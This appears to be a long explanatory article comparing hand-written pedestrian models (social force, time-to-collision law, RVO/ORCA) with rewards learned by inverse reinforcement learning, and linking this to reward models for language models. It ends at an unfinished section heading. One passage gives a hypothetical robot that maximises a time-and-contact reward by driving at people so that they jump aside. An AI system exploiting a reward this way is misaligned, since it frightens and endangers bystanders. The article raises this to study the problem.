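# When hand-specified behaviour models beat learned reward functions: evidence from crowd simulation and its bearing on reward models for AI

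## What exactly is being compared?

Crowd simulation is the computer modelling of how groups of people walk. Engineers use it to lay out stations and stadiums and to plan evacuations. A neighbouring field, trajectory prediction, forecasts where pedestrians near a robot or self-driving car will be a few seconds from now. In both fields, some models are short rules written by a person, and others are flexible models fitted to recordings of real walkers. Researchers have compared the two categories many times, but the comparisons are hard to interpret, mostly because the two categories cover five different kinds of model.

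The smallest crowd is two people, such as two who enter a corridor from opposite ends and walk towards each other. Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues staged this encounter at a hospital in Bordeaux for *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009). They used forty volunteers and a corridor 7.88 m long and 1.75 m wide, and reconstructed 123 trajectories of people avoiding someone who was walking towards them. In a second condition, the volunteers walked round a person who stood still. They mostly kept their speed and changed direction, and slowed down noticeably only when the other person was straight ahead and they had to pick a side. They picked the right slightly more often. When both people were moving, the preference for the right was much stronger. *Physics-based modeling and data representation of pedestrian pairwise interactions*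 (2018) reports that two people walking towards each other occasionally bump into each other.

Now suppose someone wants a model of the encounter. What could they build?

### Five kinds of model

Modellers could write a *rule of motion*, which computes each walker's next movement directly from current positions and speeds. Moussaïd and colleagues did this with a version of the social force model, which treats the pull of a destination and the push of other people and walls as physical forces. Two of its parameters are a person's preferred walking speed (1.29 m/s on average) and the time they take to return to it (0.54 s).

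They could instead specify what walkers want as a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and have a planning algorithm look for the path with the highest total. If people choose both the terms and their weights, it is a *hand-set reward*. For a corridor, it might subtract one point for every second of walking and ten for touching somebody. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) describes a real example by Karasev and colleagues, who assigned costs (rewards with the sign flipped) by hand to sidewalks, crosswalks, roads and grass, and predicted pedestrians' routes from them.

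The same reward can have *hand-chosen features and learned weights*. A feature is a measured quantity such as the distance to the nearest person, and the usual form is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k$$

People pick the features $f$, and an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm finds the weights $w$ that best explain how recorded walkers behaved. According to the survey, Chung and Huang used this method with path length, avoidance of fixed obstacles, avoidance of moving obstacles, and smoothness of steering as the features.

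In a *neural reward*, a network also determines the features. Huang and colleagues, also in the survey, trained two networks to produce a reward from video, then ran a standard shortest-path algorithm on the result. A planner still maximises the reward, but nobody wrote the reward's terms by hand.

The last kind of model, the *learned predictor*, has no reward. The best-known example, *Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016), runs a copy of one recurrent network (a network that carries a memory from step to step) for each pedestrian, shares information between neighbouring copies, and outputs a probability distribution over each person's next position. A learned predictor needn't be a neural network. In *Crowds by example* (Lerner, Chrysanthou and Lischinski, 2007), each simulated person searches a store of tracked video for the situation most like their own and copies what the real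 pedestrian did next.

Surveys often make fewer distinctions than this. Korbmacher and Tordeux's *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods* (2021) compares "knowledge-based" models with deep learning and mentions inverse reinforcement learning only in passing, as something close to a hybrid. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts pedestrian models into physics-based, data-driven and hybrid, a scheme that would presumably put a learned reward and Social LSTM in the same category. Rudenko and colleagues separate planning with a pre-defined reward from planning with a learned one, but they group linear and neural rewards together.

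Merging different kinds of learned model is a problem because a win over one kind is no evidence about another. Social LSTM, for example, does not represent a reward, so a hand-written rule of motion that predicts better than Social LSTM has not been shown to beat inverse reinforcement learning. Rudenko and colleagues concluded in 2019 that too few studies had compared accuracy across approaches to say whether the choice of approach still mattered.

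The categories also overlap. Alahi and colleagues chose their network's settings by testing it on a synthetic crowd generated with the social force model, so even the standard example of learning from data depends partly on a written rule.

### Readable and hand-written are different properties

It is tempting to treat "hand-specified" and "interpretable" as synonyms. They come apart in both directions.

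A reward with four learned weights is about as easy to understand as a model can be. If the weight on avoiding moving obstacles were five times the weight on path length, anyone could see that and dispute it, even though no person chose the number. A list of two hundred written rules, with exceptions and an order of priority, can be opaque even to the people who wrote it. Small written models can also have parameters that are hard to judge. In the law that Moussaïd and colleagues wrote for how one walker affects another, one parameter controls how quickly the slowing-down effect fades as the other person moves away from the line straight ahead. Its meaning is definite, but few people could guess a sensible value for it.

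A hand-specified model can still be based on data. Moussaïd and colleagues first measured the average effect of one walker on another at each distance and angle, chose simple functions that matched the measurements, and then used an optimisation algorithm to set the parameters so that simulated paths came close to the recorded ones. From here on, *hand-specified model* means one whose form people wrote down and whose few parameters have a stated meaning, whether a person or an algorithm set their values.

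Keeping the two properties apart helps in deciding what deserves the credit. Korbmacher and Tordeux point out that if a pandemic makes people keep further apart, a modeller can raise the relevant parameter of a knowledge-based model without collecting anything new, while a deep network needs fresh recordings. That's a good argument for readable parameters. It works almost as well for a learned linear reward, where the modeller would raise the weight on distance to other people. (In both cases they still have to know how far to raise it.)

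### Three uses and four kinds of shift

A model can be used for prediction, simulation or control, and it can be good at one and poor at another. *Prediction* means using a model to estimate where our two walkers will be in five seconds. *Simulation* means putting three hundred people in the corridor, running the model until the last of them leaves, and checking whether lanes form and how many people collide. *Control* means using the model to choose what a robot in the corridor does.

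The gap between prediction and simulation is well documented. Liang and Lee (2026), in *Simulation of collision avoidance behavior in crowd movement by data-driven approach*, observe that learned models now stay close to people's true paths but still produce far too many collisions. They trained a network on recordings of two-way flow in a corridor, then let it run by itself. When the training objective had no collision terms, the collision rate between people walking in opposite directions was 9.87%, compared with 0.34% in the real experiment. Adding hand-written penalties for collisions and for standing too close reduced it to 0.36%.

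Researchers also tend to use the two approaches for different tasks. According to Korbmacher and Tordeux, those who write rules mostly simulate dense crowds and check whether flow and lanes look right, while those who train networks mostly predict the paths of a few pedestrians over a few seconds and measure the distance from the true paths. Most of the evidence for each approach therefore comes from the task it is usually used for.

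"Unfamiliar conditions" also needs a definition. Researchers call a test *out of distribution* when its conditions differ from those of the data used to fit the model, but the term is of little use unless they also say how the conditions differ. Four differences are common.

- *A new place.* Rudenko and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office where somebody has moved the furniture, so that the walking patterns it learned no longer fit the floor plan. Written models have the same problem. The Bordeaux model contains a small number, 0.005, for the preference for passing on the right. In Japan, where people tend to pass on the left, Moussaïd and colleagues note that the number should be negative. Until someone flips the sign, the model is wrong there.
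- *A new density.* A model fitted to pairs may or may not hold for crowds. Moussaïd and colleagues tried theirs on a busy shopping street, where they had tracked 2,670 pedestrians, by simply adding up the effects of all the pairs. It reproduced the two opposing lanes that they had filmed. This is an encouraging result for a hand-specified model, though no learned model took the same test.
- *A longer run.* In closed-loop simulation the model's own outputs become its next inputs. An error of a few centimetres puts a walker somewhere slightly odd, the next step starts from there, and the errors can build up.
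- *Optimisation pressure.* Here the place and the crowd can stay the same. What changes is that an algorithm now searches for whatever behaviour scores highest.

The last item applies with full force only to rewards. For example, the hand-set reward that penalises taking time and touching people might describe pedestrians quite well. But a robot that maximises it can drive straight at people, who will jump out of the way, so that it loses no time and touches no one. The reward lacks a term for frightening people, which made almost no difference when it was used only to predict polite pedestrians.

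The question matters to AI researchers too, because developers who train a language model need a way to reward its answers. They can write explicit rules or use a reward model, a neural network that learns to score answers. Training then pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest.

### The recordings and the yardstick

Much of the evidence on prediction comes from less than an hour of video, which shows four outdoor scenes from above. The ETH recordings cover a university entrance (ETH, 360 people in 13 minutes) and a street by a hotel (Hotel, 390 people in 12 minutes). The UCY recordings, which Lerner and colleagues collected for their copying method, cover a shopping street (Zara, 489 people in 18 minutes) and a campus (Students or Univ, 967 people in 11.5 minutes). These figures come from *OpenTraj* (Amirian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

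Researchers usually divide this material into five sets, two of them from Zara. In a *cross-scene test*, they fit a model on four sets and test it on the fifth, repeating the process until they have tested on every set. Alahi and colleagues showed their model 3.2 seconds of each path (eight positions) and had it predict the next 4.8 seconds (twelve positions). *Schrödinger's Cat*, a July 2026 paper about a general model of how scenes move, still leaves out one scene at a time and predicts twelve positions from eight.

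Two of the five rounds don't really test on an unseen place, because the two Zara sets show the same scene and when one is the test, the other is in the training data. The scenes are also easy in some respects. Amirian and colleagues found that ETH and UCY paths are straighter than those in many other datasets, and that most of the datasets they examined, apart from staged bottlenecks, average under one person per ten square metres. A good score here is evidence about performance in a new place at modest density over about five seconds, but dense crowds, long runs and optimisation need other tests.

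The score itself is *displacement error*. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$ and $p_t$ the true one, then over $T$ steps

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step, both in metres. Suppose one of our corridor walkers drifts 0.4 m to the right to let the other pass. One model predicts that the walker goes straight on, and another predicts that the walker steps 0.4 m to the left. Both models predict the forward motion exactly.

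| Time | True sideways position (m) | Error of "straight on" (m) | Error of "steps left" (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 s | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 s | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.6 s | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **ADE** | | **0.2** | **0.4** |
| **FDE** | | **0.4** | **0.8** |

If the other walker does the same in mirror image, the "straight on" forecast has the two collide, yet its error is half that of a forecast in which both step to the other side and pass safely. Displacement error measures only how close a forecast is to what happened, not whether it was possible or sensible.

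Some authors deal with the second problem by letting a model make several guesses and scoring only the closest, which lowers the reported error and means the results can't be compared with single-guess results. The definition of ADE is also inconsistent across papers. Alahi and colleagues describe it as a mean *square* error, while Rudenko and colleagues define it as the average distance above.

A more basic reason for some suspicion of published figures is that they vary widely between papers, even for the same model. Korbmacher and Tordeux collected Social LSTM results from nine papers that used these same scenes, with the same observation and prediction times. The average ADE ranged from 0.08 m to 0.72 m. Rudenko and colleagues reported 0.53 m for straight-line extrapolation and 0.19 to 0.4 m for the better methods of the time. Social LSTM's results vary by more than the gap between straight-line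 extrapolation and the best of those methods, so a comparison means little unless the same team ran both models in the same way.

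## How do hand-specified models of walking work?

Most of these models are small programs that run the same loop, which *Algorithms for Microscopic Crowd Simulation* (van Toll and Pettré, 2021) describes. The simulator moves time forward in steps of about a tenth of a second. At each step, it finds who and what is near each simulated person, or *agent*, calculates the velocity (speed and direction) the agent would have if nobody else were around, adjusts that velocity to allow for the others, and moves the agent. The models differ mainly in how they adjust the velocity. Some add up pushes from the surroundings, and others search through possible velocities for a good one.

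### The social force model

In *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, Helbing and Molnár (1995) introduced the model that the Bordeaux team later adapted. Each force in the model is an acceleration. They stressed that a social force measures how strongly a person is motivated to speed up, slow down or turn, and is not a physical push.

The first force pulls the walker back towards the velocity they want:

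$$F_{\text{drive}} = \frac{v^0 e - v}{\tau}$$

Here $v^0$ is the desired speed, $e$ the direction of the destination, $v$ the current velocity, and $\tau$ the relaxation time, which controls how quickly the walker corrects a deviation. Helbing and Molnár set $\tau$ to 0.5 s and noted that smaller values make people walk more aggressively. They drew desired speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.34 m/s.

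The second force pushes the walker away from other people and fades with distance. If the other person is standing still, its strength is

$$F_{\text{rep}} = \frac{V^0}{\sigma}\, e^{-b/\sigma}$$

where $b$ is the distance between the two people's centres, $V^0$ = 2.1 m²/s² sets the strength, and $\sigma$ = 0.3 m sets the reach. Every extra 0.3 m of distance divides the push by about 2.7.

Suppose a walker is moving at 1.0 m/s, wants to move at 1.3 m/s, and has someone standing 0.9 m straight ahead. Then

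$$F_{\text{drive}} = \frac{1.3 - 1.0}{0.5} = 0.6 \text{ m/s}^2, \qquad F_{\text{rep}} = \frac{2.1}{0.3}\, e^{-0.9/0.3} \approx 0.35 \text{ m/s}^2$$

The difference is 0.25 m/s², so the walker keeps speeding up, but less than half as fast as on an empty pavement. At 0.6 m the push would be 0.95 m/s², and the walker would slow down.

When the other person is moving, $b$ also depends on the distance they will walk in the next two seconds. For someone 3 m away walking straight at you at 1.34 m/s, $b$ is 0.98 m, about the same as for someone standing a metre away. Walls repel in the same way, with their own two constants. The model halves the force from people outside a 200-degree field of view, then adds all the forces together. It can also include attraction (to friends or shop windows) and random variation, but Helbing and Molnár left both out of their simulations.

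Each constant has a definite meaning, so we can work out by hand where the model goes wrong. Suppose the walker heads straight for the standing person and nothing turns them aside. The drive grows as they slow down, reaching 1.3/0.5 = 2.6 m/s² at a standstill, and the repulsion only matches this when the two centres are 0.3 m apart. Korbmacher and Tordeux report that a person in a grid-based model usually takes up a square 0.4 m wide, so the walker comes to rest with the two bodies overlapping. Helbing and Molnár knew that a repulsion with a hard core would be more realistic, but judged that it would change nothing because their simulated pedestrians always kept enough distance. That judgement is reasonable for a wide walkway, but much less so for a packed doorway.

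A second problem is that forces change a walker's velocity only gradually, as if people had the inertia of cars. Korbmacher and Tordeux doubt that this suits people, who can stop almost at once. They also warn that force-based models need small time steps and are prone to numerical errors.

### Time to collision instead of distance

In the social force model, someone standing still repels an approaching person equally strongly at 0.9 m whether that person is running or strolling. Two friends walking side by side repel each other the whole way, unless the modeller adds an attraction to cancel the repulsion. Both results suggest that distance is the wrong thing to measure.

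Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, used recordings to find out what pedestrians respond to. For each distance, they counted how often two pedestrians were that far apart and divided by how often this would happen if people ignored each other. They estimated the second number by shuffling the times in the recordings, so that people who had walked through at different times appeared together. A ratio far below 1 means that people avoid being that distance apart.

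When they sorted the pairs by how fast the two people were approaching each other, the ratio at a given distance depended strongly on that speed. They then replaced distance with *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two people would touch if both kept their current velocity, and the curves for slow and fast approaches coincided. Once you know the time to collision, the approach speed apparently doesn't help you predict how strongly people avoid the collision.

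Karamouzas and colleagues converted the ratio into an "energy", using a rule from statistical physics in which rare situations have high energy. The rule assumes a crowd near equilibrium, which they justified by pointing out that density and walking speed stayed roughly constant in each recording. They arrived at

$$E(t) = \frac{k}{t^2}\, e^{-t/t_0}$$

where $t$ is the time to collision, $k$ sets the overall strength, and $t_0$ = 3 s is the horizon beyond which people hardly react. At one second the energy is $0.717k$ and at two seconds it is $0.128k$, so it is about 5.6 times higher at one second. The squared term accounts for a factor of 4 and the exponential for the remaining 1.4.

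(The minus sign matters. Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, who built a learned reward on this law, print the exponent without it. Read literally, their version makes a collision thirty seconds away count about seventeen times as much as one a second away.)

To turn the law into a model of motion, Karamouzas and colleagues kept the drive towards the destination and replaced the distance-based push with a force in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. The force between two people is zero if they aren't on course to collide, so the friends can walk side by side without being pushed apart.

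The law came from 1,500 recorded paths, 1,146 of them outdoors and 354 from a laboratory experiment in Germany in which people squeezed through a bottleneck. The bottleneck crowd was about nine times as dense, but the best-fitting powers of $t$ were almost the same, 2.05 outdoors and 2.02 in the bottleneck, which is good evidence for a power of 2. The evidence for the three-second horizon is weaker. The researchers could detect no interaction beyond 2.4 seconds outdoors or 1.4 seconds in the bottleneck. They attributed these shorter limits to nearby people screening out interactions with those further away, and estimated the underlying range at about 3 seconds, in line with earlier experiments.

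The outdoor paths used to derive the law come from the ETH entrance, both Zara recordings and the UCY campus, which are all the scenes in the standard prediction benchmark except Hotel. A good score at ETH or Zara would therefore not show that the law works in an unseen place, even though people wrote the formula and it has only two constants.

### Choosing a velocity

Force models calculate how an agent should change its current velocity, while *velocity-based* models compare many velocities the agent could adopt next. The velocity-based approach comes largely from robotics. Its basic tool is the *velocity obstacle*, which is the set of all velocities that would eventually lead to a collision with a particular neighbour if that neighbour kept its current velocity. An agent that always picks a velocity outside every such set will not hit any neighbour that keeps moving at the same velocity.

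Other agents don't move predictably, because they are avoiding collisions too. Suppose two people approach each other in a corridor, and they would just miss each other if their sideways speeds differed by 0.4 m/s. Each assumes that the other will go straight on, so each sidesteps at 0.4 m/s. One step later, each sees the other moving aside, finds that walking straight is safe again, and does so, which puts them back on a collision course. They keep weaving from side to side like this all the way along the corridor.

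Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha's remedy, in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008), is for each agent to make half the change in velocity needed to avoid a collision. The agent moves at the average of its current velocity and one outside the obstacle. In the corridor, both people sidestep at 0.2 m/s, which is enough, and walking straight stays unsafe until they have passed. The researchers prove that two agents who both follow the rule, and who choose the permitted velocity closest to their current one, will pick compatible sides, avoid collision and not oscillate. The proof assumes that both agents cooperate. If one is looking at their phone and doesn't sidestep, the other's half is too little, at least until it recalculates. The modeller can also divide the effort unevenly by setting a parameter for each agent's share.

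In a dense crowd there may be no safe velocity left. Van den Berg and colleagues therefore allowed unsafe ones at a price. Their program samples 250 velocities for each agent and takes the one with the lowest penalty:

$$\text{penalty}(v') = \frac{w}{t_c(v')} + \lVert v^{\text{pref}} - v' \rVert$$

Here $t_c(v')$ is the time to the first expected collision at velocity $v'$, and $v^{\text{pref}}$ is the velocity the agent would choose if alone. The weight $w$ sets the penalty for an imminent collision relative to a detour. Suppose that carrying straight on would cause a collision in two seconds, while a safe swerve differs from the preferred velocity by 0.4 m/s. With $w = 1$, the penalty for going straight is 0.5, which is more than the swerve's 0.4, so the agent swerves. Lowering $w$ to 0.6 reduces the penalty for going straight to 0.3, and the agent carries on.

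This method is called reciprocal velocity obstacles, or RVO. Its successor, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), replaces each cone-shaped set of forbidden velocities with a straight line and permits every velocity on one side of it. A standard technique called linear programming then finds the exact permitted velocity closest to the agent's preferred one, without sampling. If the lines leave no velocity permitted, the agent takes the least forbidden one. Van Toll and Pettré point out that this particular geometry makes ORCA fast but also hard to extend to other behaviour, and that neither RVO nor ORCA is necessarily designed to produce human-like movement. ORCA often represents hand-written models in comparisons with learned ones, so a learned model that predicts people better than ORCA has beaten a method designed mainly to prevent collisions.

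### Two rules of thumb

Force models compute each neighbour's effect on a walker separately. When a walker faces three people at once, the modeller has to decide whether to add the three reactions, average them, or count only the reaction to the nearest person. Moussaïd, Helbing and Theraulaz (2011), in *How simple rules determine pedestrian behavior and crowd disasters*, argued that there is no good way to decide this, and that people look for a gap rather than react to neighbours one at a time.

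Their agent scans every direction $\alpha$ in its field of view and computes $f(\alpha)$, how far it could walk that way before hitting something, up to a horizon $d_{\max}$. It chooses the direction that minimises

$$d(\alpha) = d_{\max}^2 + f(\alpha)^2 - 2\, d_{\max}\, f(\alpha) \cos(\alpha_0 - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the direction of the destination. This is the cosine rule from school geometry. It gives the square of the distance that would remain to a point on the horizon in the destination's direction, after walking as far as possible along $\alpha$. Take a horizon of 10 m and a straight path that is free for only 3 m, which leaves 7 m to go. A clear path 30 degrees to one side would leave 5.2 m, so the agent turns. A clear path at 45 degrees would leave 7.7 m, and the agent would rather keep going straight.

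The other rule sets the speed. The agent walks at its comfortable speed unless the first obstacle in the chosen direction is less than half a second away, in which case it slows until the obstacle is half a second away again. At 1.3 m/s, it slows only within 0.65 m of an obstacle. The agent therefore turns early and brakes late, as the volunteers in the Bordeaux corridor did, and the model reproduced their average avoidance paths well.

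Moussaïd and colleagues dealt with overlapping bodies by adding a force that is zero until two people touch and then grows with the overlap. Unlike a social force, it represents physical pushing. *Torso crowds*, a paper about very dense crowds, describes the opposite fault in social-force and RVO models. Agents in these models always avoid contact, even if everyone has to stop, whereas people in real dense crowds often bump into each other.

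### Where lanes and clogging come from

If you fill a simulated corridor with people walking both ways from random starting positions, they form lanes, even though none of these models contains a rule about lanes.

Someone walking into an oncoming stream has to dodge again and again, moving a little to the side each time. Lanes form because walkers keep shifting this way until they happen to be behind somebody with the same direction and speed, where they have almost nothing to dodge and mostly stop shifting. Each person who settles also makes the place behind them more comfortable for the next person going the same way. Helbing and Molnár simulated a walkway 10 m wide and 50 m long and found four lanes. At a fixed density of 0.3 people per square metre, the number of lanes rose steadily with the width of the walkway, by roughly one for every 2.8 m.

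The other models also produce lanes. Karamouzas and colleagues got them with 300 agents in a hallway 20 m wide, Moussaïd and colleagues with their two rules of thumb, and van den Berg, Patil and colleagues, in *Interactive Navigation of Multiple Agents in Crowded Environments*, with 400 RVO agents at a crossroads. Lanes are therefore weak evidence of which rule people follow, because a push that depends on distance, a push that depends on time, a geometric rule for robots and a search for gaps all produce them.

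Doorways are different because everyone is driven toward the same small gap. When Karamouzas and colleagues simulated 150 agents leaving a room through a narrow door, agents arriving from different angles blocked one another and formed an arch around the exit, much as grains jam above the hole in a hopper. Helbing and Molnár simulated two groups passing through a door in opposite directions. Once one person got through, others going the same way could follow easily, until pressure from the waiting group stopped them and that group began to pass through instead. The balance of forces produced this alternation without any agent deciding to take turns.

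The speed rule of Moussaïd and colleagues also makes it easy to see how a traffic jam starts. One person brakes, the gap behind them closes, and the next person has to brake too. In the simulations, these waves of braking travelled backwards at about 0.6 m/s when bodies covered between 40 and 65 per cent of the floor. At higher densities, contact forces made whole groups lurch in unpredictable directions. The sizes of these lurches followed nearly the same distribution as those in surveillance footage of a real crowd disaster. This result depends specifically on the contact force, because nothing else in the model transmits pushes.

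Karamouzas and colleagues used a more demanding test than lane formation. They ran several models, all hand-specified, and checked whether the energy law could be recovered from the simulated paths as it had been from recordings. A distance-based social force model showed no dependence on time to collision, and neither the rules of thumb nor a model in which walkers minimise effort matched the law consistently. Their own model did, as expected, because they had built it from the law.

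### Written rules as costs

RVO's penalty is already a reward with the sign flipped. It has two features and one weight, and RVO searches for the velocity with the best score. The other models look different, but *Generalized Microscopic Crowd Simulation using Costs in Velocity Space* (van Toll, Grzeskowiak et al., 2020) showed that many of them can take the same form. Each becomes a *cost function*, which gives a number to every velocity the agent could adopt next, plus a method for finding a velocity with a low cost.

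The social force example can be rewritten in one line. For the walker with someone standing 0.9 m ahead, let the cost of the next speed $v'$ be

$$C(v') = (v' - 1.3)^2 + 0.35\, v'$$

The first term penalises departing from the desired speed, and the second penalises moving towards the person ahead. At the current speed of 1.0 m/s, the slope of this cost function is $2(1.0 - 1.3) + 0.35 = -0.25$. Moving down the slope therefore means speeding up at 0.25 m/s², the same acceleration that the forces gave. In general, a force model takes a small step down the slope of a cost function of this kind at every moment.

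The walker's speed depends on the search method as well as the cost function. A small step lasting a tenth of a second takes the walker to 1.025 m/s, whereas jumping straight to the minimum of the same cost function would give 1.13 m/s.

| Model | What the cost penalises | How the agent searches |
|---|---|---|
| Social force | Leaving the desired velocity; moving towards people who are near | Small step downhill |
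| Time-to-collision law | Leaving the desired velocity; moving so as to bring a collision closer | Small step downhill |
| RVO | Leaving the preferred velocity; a short time to collision | Tries sampled velocities |
| ORCA | Leaving the preferred velocity; any forbidden velocity | Solves for the optimum exactly |
| Rules of thumb | Distance still to go when the path is blocked | Tries directions, then sets the speed |

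In *UMANS (Unified Microscopic Agent Navigation Simulator)*, the program the French research institute Inria released with this work, users can combine any cost function with any search method, but the combinations don't always work. ORCA's cost function originally assigned forbidden velocities the largest number the computer could store. An exact solver can handle this, but gradient descent can't, because the cost is the same across the forbidden velocities and gives the agent no direction to follow. In a note on the code, van Toll says he replaced that number with a more meaningful cost so that the other search methods could use it.

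Translating a rule into a cost proves little by itself, because any rule can be written as a cost that measures the distance from the velocity the rule would have picked. We learn something about what walkers want only when the cost's terms have a meaning apart from the rule, as time to collision does. These costs also apply only to the next velocity, and the agent chooses again a tenth of a second later. A reward in the usual sense adds up over a whole path, so a planner can accept a bad moment now for a better route. Because RVO agents look only one step ahead, they can, as van den Berg and colleagues admit, get stuck in a U-shaped obstacle unless a separate route planner guides them out.

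Still, the translation shows that hand-specified models and learned rewards are much less different than they appear. If a modeller kept RVO's two features but fitted $w$ to recordings instead of choosing it, the result would be a learned reward in the simplest sense. Van Toll and Pettré describe a 2010 model by Karamouzas and Overmars that comes close to this. Its cost has three weighted parts (change from the current velocity, departure from the preferred one, and time to collision), and its equations and parameters came from experiments in which two people had to avoid each other. Gonon and Billard did learn a reward, using a smoothed version of the time-to-collision energy as one of four features and an algorithm to find the weights.

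## How is a reward function learned from recorded walking?

Fitting reward weights to recordings requires a rule that connects rewards to behaviour. The recordings show different people doing different things in the same situation, so the obvious rule, that people take the path with the highest reward, does not fit the data.

Suppose people crossing a hall can take a direct path of 10 m that passes close to somebody, or a path of 12 m that keeps clear of everyone. Out of 100 people, 80 take the longer path. Let $w_1$ be the penalty for each metre walked and $w_2$ the penalty for a close pass, so that the direct path has a reward of $-10w_1 - w_2$ and the longer one a reward of $-12w_1$. If everyone maximised this reward, people would use both paths only if the two rewards were equal, which means $w_2 = 2w_1$. The 80–20 split would add no further information. Worse, setting both penalties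 to zero would fit these recordings, and any others, perfectly, because every path would have the same reward.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the rule probabilistic. They required the model's paths to have the same average features as the recorded ones, such as the same average length. Many probability distributions over paths satisfy this, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the matching allows. It has a simple form:

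$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{R(\zeta')}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a path and $R(\zeta)$ is the total reward along it. The normalising constant $Z$ is the sum of $e^R$ over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

In the hall, the longer path is four times as popular as the direct one, so $e^{w_2 - 2w_1} = 4$ and therefore

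$$w_2 - 2w_1 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

With thousands of paths nobody can solve for the weights like this, so an algorithm adjusts them until the recorded paths are as probable as possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R = \sum_k w_k f_k$, and $\tilde{f}_k$ is the average of feature $k$ over the recorded paths, then the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

$$L(w) = \sum_k w_k \tilde{f}_k - \ln Z(w), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \tilde{f}_k - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\, f_k(\zeta)$$

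The gradient is the observed average of each feature minus the average predicted with the current weights. In the hall, the two features are minus the length and minus the number of close passes, so the weights are penalties per metre and per close pass. If both penalties start at zero, the model predicts a 50–50 split, with an average length of 11 m and 0.5 close passes per person. The recorded averages are 11.6 m and 0.2. The algorithm therefore raises the penalty for a close pass and lowers the penalty for a metre, then recomputes the predicted averages and repeats until they match the recorded ones.

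Predicting the averages takes the most computation, because someone who makes ten moves with five options each time has nearly ten million possible paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every path by working backwards from the destination. For each location, their algorithm adds up $e^R$ over all the ways to continue, using the totals it has already found for neighbouring locations. These totals give the probability of each move, and a forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each location.

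The recordings were of taxis, not pedestrians. They covered 25 drivers and over 100,000 miles in Pittsburgh, and the algorithm learned weights for 22 hand-chosen features, such as road type and kind of turn. On trips the algorithm had not seen, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 72.4% for a hand-set reward based only on expected travel time. The learned weights did better, but the training and test trips came from the same road network.

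Unlike roads, other pedestrians move unpredictably, so a path can turn out well through luck as well as through choice. The formula above doesn't separate the two. A later version, maximum *causal* entropy, lets each choice depend only on what the walker could have known at the time. Gleave and Toyer described it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

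### More flexible rewards, and sampling

If the reward is a weighted sum with a single weight on distance to the nearest person, moving from 3 m to 2.5 m away lowers the reward by as much as moving from 1 m to 0.5 m, which can't be right. A modeller can fix this by adding features or by letting the algorithm learn the shape of the reward.

One way is to use a *Gaussian process*, which treats the reward as an unknown smooth function of the features, so situations with similar features get similar rewards. In situations unlike any in the recordings, the estimate returns to a default value and its error bars widen, which is a useful warning that it is less reliable there. But people still have to design the features, as *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) pointed out.

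*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, so there is no longer a single weight that shows how much a close pass lowers the reward. Training still compares observed with expected behaviour, but now by the number of visits to each location. If people visited a location less often than the current reward predicts, training lowers the network's reward for that location, and the rewards of locations with similar inputs tend to fall too.

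A flexible reward function can also go wrong more easily between the recorded paths. Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to produce a map of rewards for a robot that meets a person at a narrow doorway. They had only 15 demonstrations, made by people in a simulated building, so they generated extra paths from random starting points nearby. This left isolated spots where the reward differed sharply from that of neighbouring spots, and a robot could get stuck there. They added a penalty for such differences, which restored by hand some of the smoothness that a Gaussian process assumes.

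The normalising constant becomes a problem in crowds. Kathuria and colleagues used a grid of 60 by 60 cells, so one person has 3,600 possible positions. Twenty people have $3{,}600^{20}$ joint positions, more than $10^{71}$, and no backward pass can visit them all. The usual remedy is to estimate $Z$ from a sample of $N$ paths:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R(\zeta_i)}}{q(\zeta_i)}$$

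where $q(\zeta_i)$ is the probability with which the sampler draws path $\zeta_i$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for paths that the sampler draws too often. The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off if the sampler rarely draws the paths with high rewards.

Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to learn a neural reward from the UCY recordings. They trained a simulated walker to maximise the current reward, and drew half of their sample from its stored attempts and half from the recorded paths. The recordings show where people went but not which action they chose, so Baghi and Dudek used a constant in place of the unknown probability of each recorded action. They call this approximation crude, though it was good enough for training. But in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020),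 an exact algorithm learned rewards better than approximate ones did. When a learned reward does badly, the cause may therefore be the approximation rather than the idea of learning a reward.

### The case for transfer

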